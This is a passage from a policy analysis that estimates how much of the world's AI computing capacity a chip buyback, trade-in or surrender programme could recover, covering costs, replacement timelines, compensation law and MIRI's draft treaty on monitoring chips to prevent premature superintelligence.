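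| Owners outside China | Share of world capacity | Voluntary trade-in | Compulsory buyback at market price | Surrender below market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest | 71% | 61–89% | 98–100% | 80–98% |
| Other traceable firms | 15% | 42–88% | 85–95% | 50–73% |
| Hard to trace | 5% | 6–50% | 60–85% | 2–42% |

For the trade-in, the rates for the five largest firms come from research irradiators (61%, including signed contracts) and blood irradiators (89%), which American institutions could give up on the same terms. The range for other firms runs from 42%, the share of projects that American carriers replacing Huawei equipment had finished soon after the deadline, to 88%, the rate for Volkswagen's American buyback. The last range runs from the rate for consumer recalls announced by press release to the rate for those with direct notice.

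For the surrender order, the middle range is based on compliance for gold coin (50%) and gold certificates (73%), and the bottom range on compliance with American gun registration orders. The 80–98% range for the top five firms is a judgement, because no past case gives a percentage for firms that large. The closest case is Britain's order to remove Huawei equipment, which relied on fines instead of reimbursement. Most operators seemed to be on course to meet it.

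Adding up the groups gives coverage within the participating countries. Multiplying that by their share of the world's capacity gives global coverage. For the low end of the compulsory buyback, with every country but China taking part, that is 93.8% × 91% ≈ 85%.

| Programme | Inferred coverage where it applies | World, if only the US takes part | World, if all but China take part | World, if every country takes part |
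|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary trade-in | 55–87% | 39–62% | 50–79% | 53–85% |
| Compulsory buyback at market price | 94–98% | 68–71% | 85–90% | 91–96% |
| Surrender below market price | 71–91% | 51–65% | 64–83% | 68–88% |

The last column adds the two Chinese groups, assuming that lawful owners comply at the same rate as other traceable firms and that compliance for smuggled chips is 5–30%. The American column assumes that the mix of owners is the same in the United States as elsewhere outside China. It may be too low, because Washington could also order American companies to retire the chips in their foreign data centres. CoreWeave, xAI and the five companies own 78% of world capacity, while 72% of world capacity is in the United States.

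The low end of each range assumes that every rate is low and the high end that every rate is high, so the ends are less likely than the middle. The ranges for the trade-in and the surrender order overlap substantially, which suggests that a generous voluntary offer could do as well as a compulsory order with low compensation. But the trade-in would probably take longer. The irradiator programme took about a decade to reach 89%, and most of today's AI chips will be obsolete in a decade.

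### Which input moves the result most

Take the compulsory buyback with every country but China, and set each compliance rate to the middle of its range. World coverage is then about 87%. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Values tried | World coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Participating countries | The US alone, or every country | 69% or 93% |
| Google | Keeps all its chips, or complies | 63% or 87% |
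| Smuggled stock at the end of 2025 | 1.6 million or 290,000 H100-equivalents | 83% or 89% |
| The 13% held by "everyone else" | All hard to trace, or all traceable | 86% or 88% |
| Compliance of the five largest | 98% or 100% | 87% or 88% |
| Compliance of other traceable firms | 85% or 95% | 87% or 88% |
| Compliance of owners who are hard to trace | 60% or 85% | 87% or 88% |

(The third row assumes that any extra smuggled chips came out of the holdings now credited to smaller owners outside China.)

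Google's row matters so much because the company owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). One owner's refusal has almost no effect on a recall of a million cars, but a successful lawsuit by Google could reduce this programme's coverage by about 25 percentage points. That is several times the reduction that all the world's smuggled chips could cause. The 98–100% range is therefore misleading in that it assumes all five will comply.

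Ownership is also more complicated than the shares suggest. Some chips that Epoch attributes to a technology company belong partly to a data-centre developer or outside investors, and others are collateral for loans. A company might be willing to surrender chips that its lenders have a claim on, and the government would have to decide who gets the money.

In the voluntary trade-in, world coverage depends far more on compliance by the five largest owners than on compliance by the hard-to-trace owners. Raising compliance from 61% to 89% among the five largest adds 20 percentage points to coverage, while raising it from 6% to 50% among the hard-to-trace owners adds about 2.

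Participation is the input that a programme's designers can influence least. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) notes that seven years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech that started serious talks. Governments then took three years to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another to bring it into force. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour today might stop covering its running costs in about seven years, so a treaty that took eleven years would mostly apply to chips not yet made. Bernabei and colleagues also expect countries with young AI industries, such as France, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, to be wary of a scheme led by the United States. About 18% of the world's capacity is outside the United States and China.

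### What the payments would cost

The world has perhaps 24 million AI chips, about half of them sold in 2026. On the rental assumptions used earlier, an H100 with three years left is worth $18,800 to its owner. A Blackwell chip that rents for $3 an hour, costs $5,600 a year to run and has five years left is worth about $35,000. If those two figures are fair averages for the older and newer halves of the stock, its total value is

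12 million × $18,800 + 12 million × $35,000 ≈ $650 billion

Leaving out China's 9% of capacity lowers this to about $590 billion, and buying 94–98% of the rest would cost $550–580 billion. The chip count alone could be wrong by a third, so the true cost could easily be $400 billion or $750 billion.

Buyers' spending on chips gives a rough check on the $650 billion figure. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and systems totalled $264 billion from early 2022 to October 2025, according to Epoch AI's table. Sales have since grown very fast, and Nvidia's revenue from all its products was $96.2 billion in a single quarter (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia beats, Taiwan wins — and hyperscalers race to make AI pay*). If AI chips brought in an average of $70 billion a quarter over the year after October 2025, buyers have paid Nvidia about $540 billion. Other makers supply about a third of new capacity, so $650 billion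 is at least the right order of magnitude for the whole stock, much of which is less than a year old.

The whole programme would cost far more than any past buyback, but only about as much as the five largest cloud operators spend on property and equipment in nine or ten months. They spent $181.5 billion in the June quarter, according to *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026).

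Paying for the chips alone would leave owners with large losses. Chen calculates that only 26.8 cents of each dollar those operators spent went to Nvidia. They bought some chips elsewhere, but much of the money must have gone on buildings, power supply, cooling and other equipment, which would earn little without chips. A trade-in would keep the buildings and equipment in use. Replacing the roughly 45 million H100-equivalents outside China with new chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, would take about 18 million chips and cost $640 billion at $35,000 each. If the government paid half, as the American irradiator programme does, its share would be about $320 billion. Owners might agree to pay the other half because they would get newer chips that do more work for the same electricity.

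### How long replacements would take

At the growth rate that Epoch reports, makers are now shipping roughly 11 million H100-equivalents a quarter. The time needed to replace 45 million depends on how much of that output the programme could get:

| Share of new chips used as replacements | Output stays at today's level | Output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 months | 8 months |
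| One third | 36 months | 16 months |

Nobody would use all new chips to replace retired ones, since that would stop the industry's growth. Using a third of them is more realistic, though that is still a very large share to divert.

The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a lower production forecast, in which the United States makes the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips in 2026. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is about 17 million H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 30 million for all makers implied by Epoch's growth rate. The two estimates may not cover the same chips. If the lower one is right for the whole world, the existing stock is smaller too, but replacing it would still take about two years instead of one, assuming output stays constant and all of it goes to replacement.

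AI chips are also already in short supply. The Institute for Progress reports that their main inputs are severely oversubscribed in 2026, and that some customers are offering twice the regular price to secure them. A government that promised tens of millions of replacements by a fixed date would push prices up further, beyond the current prices assumed in the budget above.

A first stage limited to chips sold before 2025 would be much easier, because they add up to about 7 million H100-equivalents, less than three months' output. They are also the chips that most need replacing, because Nvidia's software offers attestation only from the Blackwell generation onwards.

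Some chips might not need replacing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and controls, for example, which other chips it can communicate with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also note inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips and install cameras. Cameras would make it hard to move a chip unnoticed, though they wouldn't show what it is computing. Inspecting the five largest owners while they wait for replacements or retrofits would achieve more than pursuing thousands of small owners.

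### What the law would require governments to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins that growers had to set aside for the government, the Supreme Court held that this applies to goods as well as land. The government would therefore have to pay owners for any chips it physically took from them.

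The law is less clear if the government bans the use of a chip but leaves it with its owner. In *Horne* the Court distinguished physical seizure from regulation that makes goods less valuable, which owners have to expect. A rule that made owners disable their chips might count as regulation, though owners would argue that destroying all of a chip's value amounts to taking it. The bump-stock cases don't settle the matter. A federal appeals court rejected owners' claims for compensation in 2021 because the law already banned machine guns when they bought the devices, but the Supreme Court has since held that bump stocks are not machine guns. The appeals court's reasoning also wouldn't apply to H100s, which were legal when their owners bought them.

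The gold order is a poor precedent for paying less than market value. In *Nortz v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court rejected a claim over gold certificates. It reasoned that the holder had lost nothing because he would have had to surrender any gold he received to the government at the official price. Congress also has special powers over money that do not extend to chips.

Just compensation normally means market value at the time the government takes the property, ignoring any change in value that the programme itself caused. It generally excludes knock-on losses, such as those from a data centre left empty, so a lawful payment could still be less than the owner would willingly accept. If Congress authorised a seizure but set the price too low, courts would usually let it go ahead and leave owners to sue for the difference. A surrender order that paid less than market value might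 therefore save little money, while giving owners a reason to hide chips or delay. Rules vary outside the United States, but the European Court of Human Rights also normally expects payment reasonably related to an item's value.

Requiring firms to share information raises legal problems, as seizure does. Bernabei and colleagues expect firms to resist sharing how they use their chips, and suggest collecting only what is strictly necessary for verification. For a register, that could be each chip's serial number, model, owner and location.

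### Design choices

A government could begin that register long before it decides to retire any chips. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures governments would have to start early, and suggest combining owners' reports with physical inspections to locate the chips. A register would add little for the five largest companies, since chipmakers already know who they are, but it matters for the owners of the other 20% of capacity outside China. Applying the compulsory buyback's rates to those owners, instead of the surrender order's, adds about 7 points to world coverage, though part of that gain comes from the buyback's better price.

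With the register, the programme could also notify owners directly. The five largest owners need only a phone call each, so most of the effort would go into finding smaller firms through distributors, cloud marketplaces and repair contracts. Makers could help by refusing to service a chip until its current owner had registered it.

A cut-off date is more urgent for chips than it was for guns, because the stock grows so quickly. If a government announced a buyback and opened it six months later, makers would ship another 22 million H100-equivalents in the meantime, nearly half of today's stock, even if output didn't grow. Paying only for chips shipped before the announcement would stop people from buying new ones to sell to the government. The ban would still have to cover later purchases, or buyers could rebuild the unmonitored stock.

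A trade-in programme must also define which chips it will accept as replacements. The Chip Security Act's requirements would not be strict enough by themselves. The version that Rehman quotes requires mechanisms only "to the maximum extent practicable", and Newsroom America lists company attestations among the ways to comply. A firm could therefore swap an unmonitored chip for one whose location is backed only by the firm's own statement.

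Deadlines should follow the supply of replacements. Otherwise, owners could all compete for the same parts and crews at once, as the carriers replacing Huawei equipment did. A chip programme could start with pre-2025 chips at the largest companies, whose progress inspectors can check easily, and move on to newer chips as replacements become available. Owners with late deadlines might sell to buyers outside the programme, so restrictions on resale and export would have to apply to everyone from the first day.

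Buyback prices should differ by model and follow the market. A flat $25,000 would overpay the owner of an H100 worth $18,800 and be too low to attract the owner of a Blackwell worth $35,000. Paying the market price on the day of surrender would avoid the mistake of the 1933 gold order, whose fixed price fell behind the market, but owners who expect prices to rise would have a reason to wait. A bonus for early surrender could offset that.

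An amnesty for smuggled chips would be cheap compared with the rest of the programme, but the right price would be hard to set. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so an offer at the manufacturer's price would attract few holders. Paying the resale price for all 466,000 chips in Epoch's median estimate would cost about $24–33 billion if they sold for $35,000 new. It would also reward people who broke export law, and traders could profit by buying chips elsewhere at the manufacturer's price and handing them in as smuggled. Checking serial numbers against manufacturers' shipping records would catch most of that fraud.

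Chips that smugglers have diverted but not yet delivered may be a better target. In the Supermicro case, employees allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Some of the rest may be in warehouses in countries that would join a programme. Whoever holds them risks prosecution and may have trouble finding a buyer, so immunity and a modest payment could be enough to persuade them to hand the servers over.

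## Whether the chips left over would matter

If a retirement programme reached 90% of today's AI computing capacity, about 5 million H100-equivalents would remain outside it, nearly three times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An export-control agency might be very pleased with that result, but it would be a failure by the reasoning of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

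### MIRI's argument about absolute numbers

MIRI, an American research organisation, expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt large-scale AI training. The draft would bring existing chips into monitored facilities rather than retiring them, and owners could go on running existing models there. But inspectors would still have to find the chips, as they would for a retirement programme.

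Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not monitor only new production and ignore old chips, even if new chips will soon far outnumber them, because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". If 100,000 chips are enough to train a dangerous model, they are enough whether the world has 1 million other chips or 100 million.

They reject voluntary submission as a basis for a treaty for the same reason. Some owners would refuse, and participating governments would suspect each other of holding chips back. This suspicion could persist even if compliance were excellent, because a country that handed over every chip could be unable to prove it. To tell 99% coverage from 99.9%, officials would need to know the world total to within about 1%, and Epoch AI's sales estimates are far less precise than that.

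Scher and colleagues rate voluntary offers of paid storage and compensation as very useful for finding groups of 16 to 100 chips domestically, but only somewhat useful for reassuring other countries. They also propose that governments buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody can repair and reuse them.

The argument is sound if danger begins at some fixed amount of computation, but nobody knows what that amount is, as MIRI admits.

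### Why the line is at 16 chips

The draft bans AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban starts a little below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 operations would cost about a million dollars.

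Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform just under 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. If training achieves half of that, 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16 a second, which gives

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The owner of 16 H100s could therefore reach the monitored range in a week, but would have to run them continuously for two years to reach the ban threshold.

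Practicality also influenced the choice of threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would cross it by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Newer chips make it cheaper to cross, since seven Blackwell chips would exceed it for about $245,000, at $35,000 each.

### What 90%, 99% and 99.9% would leave

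At half its peak speed, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations a year. With a world stock of roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, the residual stock would be:

| Coverage | H100-equivalents left | Operations a year | Multiple of the 10^24 limit | OpenAI's capacity, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 million | 1.6 × 10^29 | 156,000 | 1.7 million at the end of 2025 |
| 99% | 500,000 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 15,600 | 386,000 at the end of 2024 |
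| 99.9% | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1,560 | 103,000 at the end of 2023 |

India recovered 99.3% of its cancelled banknotes, the highest reliable rate among the past programmes. The same rate for AI chips would leave 350,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Leaving only a single group of 16 would require recovering 99.99997%.

These totals overstate the danger in one respect, because they combine chips that belong to many owners. A university, a small cloud firm and a smuggler's customer are unlikely to pool their machines for one project. The largest number of chips under one owner's control is probably a better measure of the risk than the total. By that measure, the worst case is a major country staying out. China's 9% of world capacity would be about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, much of it in large data centres under one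 government.

### One large site or many small ones

Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes how they process a batch of data, adjust the model slightly and share the update, several times a second. Sharing updates is easy over the short, fast cables inside a data centre and much harder over ordinary internet connections. In one facility, 50,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in less than six hours. If the same chips were split into 3,125 unconnected groups of 16, each group would need two years to reach it, and the result would be thousands of separate small models instead of one large one.

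Distance alone does not prevent joint training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run across a dozen huge sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Small, poorly connected groups of chips are at a much greater disadvantage, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer algorithms need far less communication between chips. MIRI's draft would restrict research on such methods.

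Scattering the chips offers less protection against models that already exist, because separate copies of a model can each do useful work without constant contact. The draft concentrates on training because MIRI did not consider the models of 2025 dangerous enough to need limits on their use. Scher and colleagues accept that if just running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use too, and small groups of chips would then matter more.

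Large sites are also easier to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can usually pick out sites with more than 10,000 by their substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues set these targets for finding sites after a treaty takes effect:

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for finding it | How hard MIRI thinks it is |
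|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Probably not reliable |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | Not attempted |

For sites with 10,000 chips or fewer, the targets give inspectors roughly as long to find a site as it would need to reach the banned level of training. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it fails if training began before the treaty began. The targets also conflict with the draft's legal text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every group of more than 16 chips. MIRI evidently doesn't expect countries to meet that deadline for the smallest groups.

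### New chips, old chips and falling computation needs

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarises Epoch AI's data, puts growth at 3.3-fold a year. If that continued and governments monitored every new chip, an unmonitored tenth of today's stock would make up 3% of the total after one year and 0.9% after two.

This is a good argument if the aim is to keep monitored AI projects well ahead of unmonitored ones. It does not answer MIRI, because the 5 million H100-equivalents could still do the same training. The growth also might not continue under a treaty. The draft lets its governing council cap annual chip production, and a cap would make the old chips' share shrink more slowly.

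Wear would slowly reduce the absolute number of leftover chips. At the failure rates assumed earlier, 33,000 to 41,000 of 50,000 chips would still work after four years.

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year, an estimate based on models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the computation needed would fall 81-fold in four years, so 33,000 surviving chips could do what would have taken 2.7 million at the start.

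More recent estimates are higher and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025 and predicts about 20-fold for the following year.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until one H100 can do what 16 do now |
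|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years |
| 20-fold | 11 months |

The faster rates may not apply to leftover chips. MIRI's estimate measures how little computing power developers need to match an earlier model, and building a model more capable than any that exists may be harder. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, switching to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16.

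Still, even the threefold rate would make a fixed 16-chip limit obsolete within a few years. MIRI therefore wants to ban the research behind that rate. Without such a ban, Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually. Retiring chips would then only delay the danger, however many were retired.

### When partial coverage is enough

Export controls can work with much less complete enforcement. By the ownership estimates given earlier, smuggled chips made up about 35% of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025. If enforcement had stopped nine-tenths of the smuggling, China would have had 32% less capacity. The remaining tenth hardly matters, because the policy is meant to reduce a rival's capacity, and there is no threshold that a few remaining chips could push the rival past.

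Even a treaty might not need to find everything if its members feared exposure. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, applies a rule from cryptography. Cheating doesn't pay when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a government had 20 undeclared sites and inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each one, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. That would be a strong deterrent for most treaties, but a weaker one here if a government believed that superintelligence would put it beyond punishment. Cankaya also asks experts how much evasion would matter, so even within MIRI it is an open question how many leftover chips would be acceptable.

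### Moving chips, retrofitting them or waiting

Governments could also deal with unmonitored chips without retiring them.

| Option | Speed | Cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire and replace | 8 months to 3 years of chip production | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Complete for destroyed chips |
| Move to monitored sites | Days or weeks to locate large sites, up to 2 years for the smallest | Inspectors, security and some new buildings | Good while inspectors have access |
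| Retrofit | Weeks or months is the goal; 1–2 years is MIRI's estimate | Goal of under 10% of the hardware's cost | Unproven, and still needs guards |
| Wait for chips with built-in monitoring | 3.7–7.9 years | Little public money | None for old chips still running |

Retirement, relocation and retrofitting all miss chips that nobody finds, but they require different things of owners, which affects how many come forward. Under MIRI's draft, large data centres would stay where they are and in private hands. Groups of chips totalling less than about 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to secure sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Owners who keep their chips and most of the income from them have less reason to resist than owners who must sell, so relocation would probably cover more chips than a buyback for the same money.

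The drawback is that a country could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled both its chips and the factories that make them, but they chose the milder plan to preserve the benefits of existing AI. A trade-in would not solve the problem either, since the country could misuse the replacement chips too.

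Retrofitting adds monitoring equipment to existing data centres. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables record what goes in and out of the AI servers. The inspecting country receives only hashes, short codes that commit the owner to those records without revealing them. The inspecting country later picks random samples, and isolated computers repeat the work to check that the owner declared it truthfully. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the world's AI chips are worth $650 billion, as estimated earlier, those limits would be $65 billion and $6.5 billion. These limits are goals for a system that exists only as a working draft, and the system would still need continuous physical security.

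*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that it would take one to four years to build the mechanisms into all leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. But old chips fall behind only because newer ones are much more powerful, so waiting relies on the share argument that MIRI rejects. If a treaty slowed chip production, the wait would be longer.

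### Privacy, property and concentrated power

Monitoring exposes information that companies and governments want to keep secret. MIRI's draft would require developers to report all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 operations and give inspectors supervised access. Better technology could reduce the intrusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof processor that could confirm that a model used less than a set amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. But nobody has yet built a version secure enough for rival states. Retirement has an advantage because a destroyed chip needs no further inspection.

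Retirement interferes with property rights more than MIRI's plan does, because it takes the whole chip. MIRI's plan might also require compensation in the United States, but most owners would keep their chips, so it should cost much less than a buyout. Owners could still lose a lot if their chips were suited mainly to training the treaty banned.

The most serious political objection is that the system would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. That reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is close. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared among several countries.

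Under the draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The monitoring could include a way for the council to disable chips remotely. Either country could block the other from using it, but a third country would have no vote if both wanted to disable its chips.
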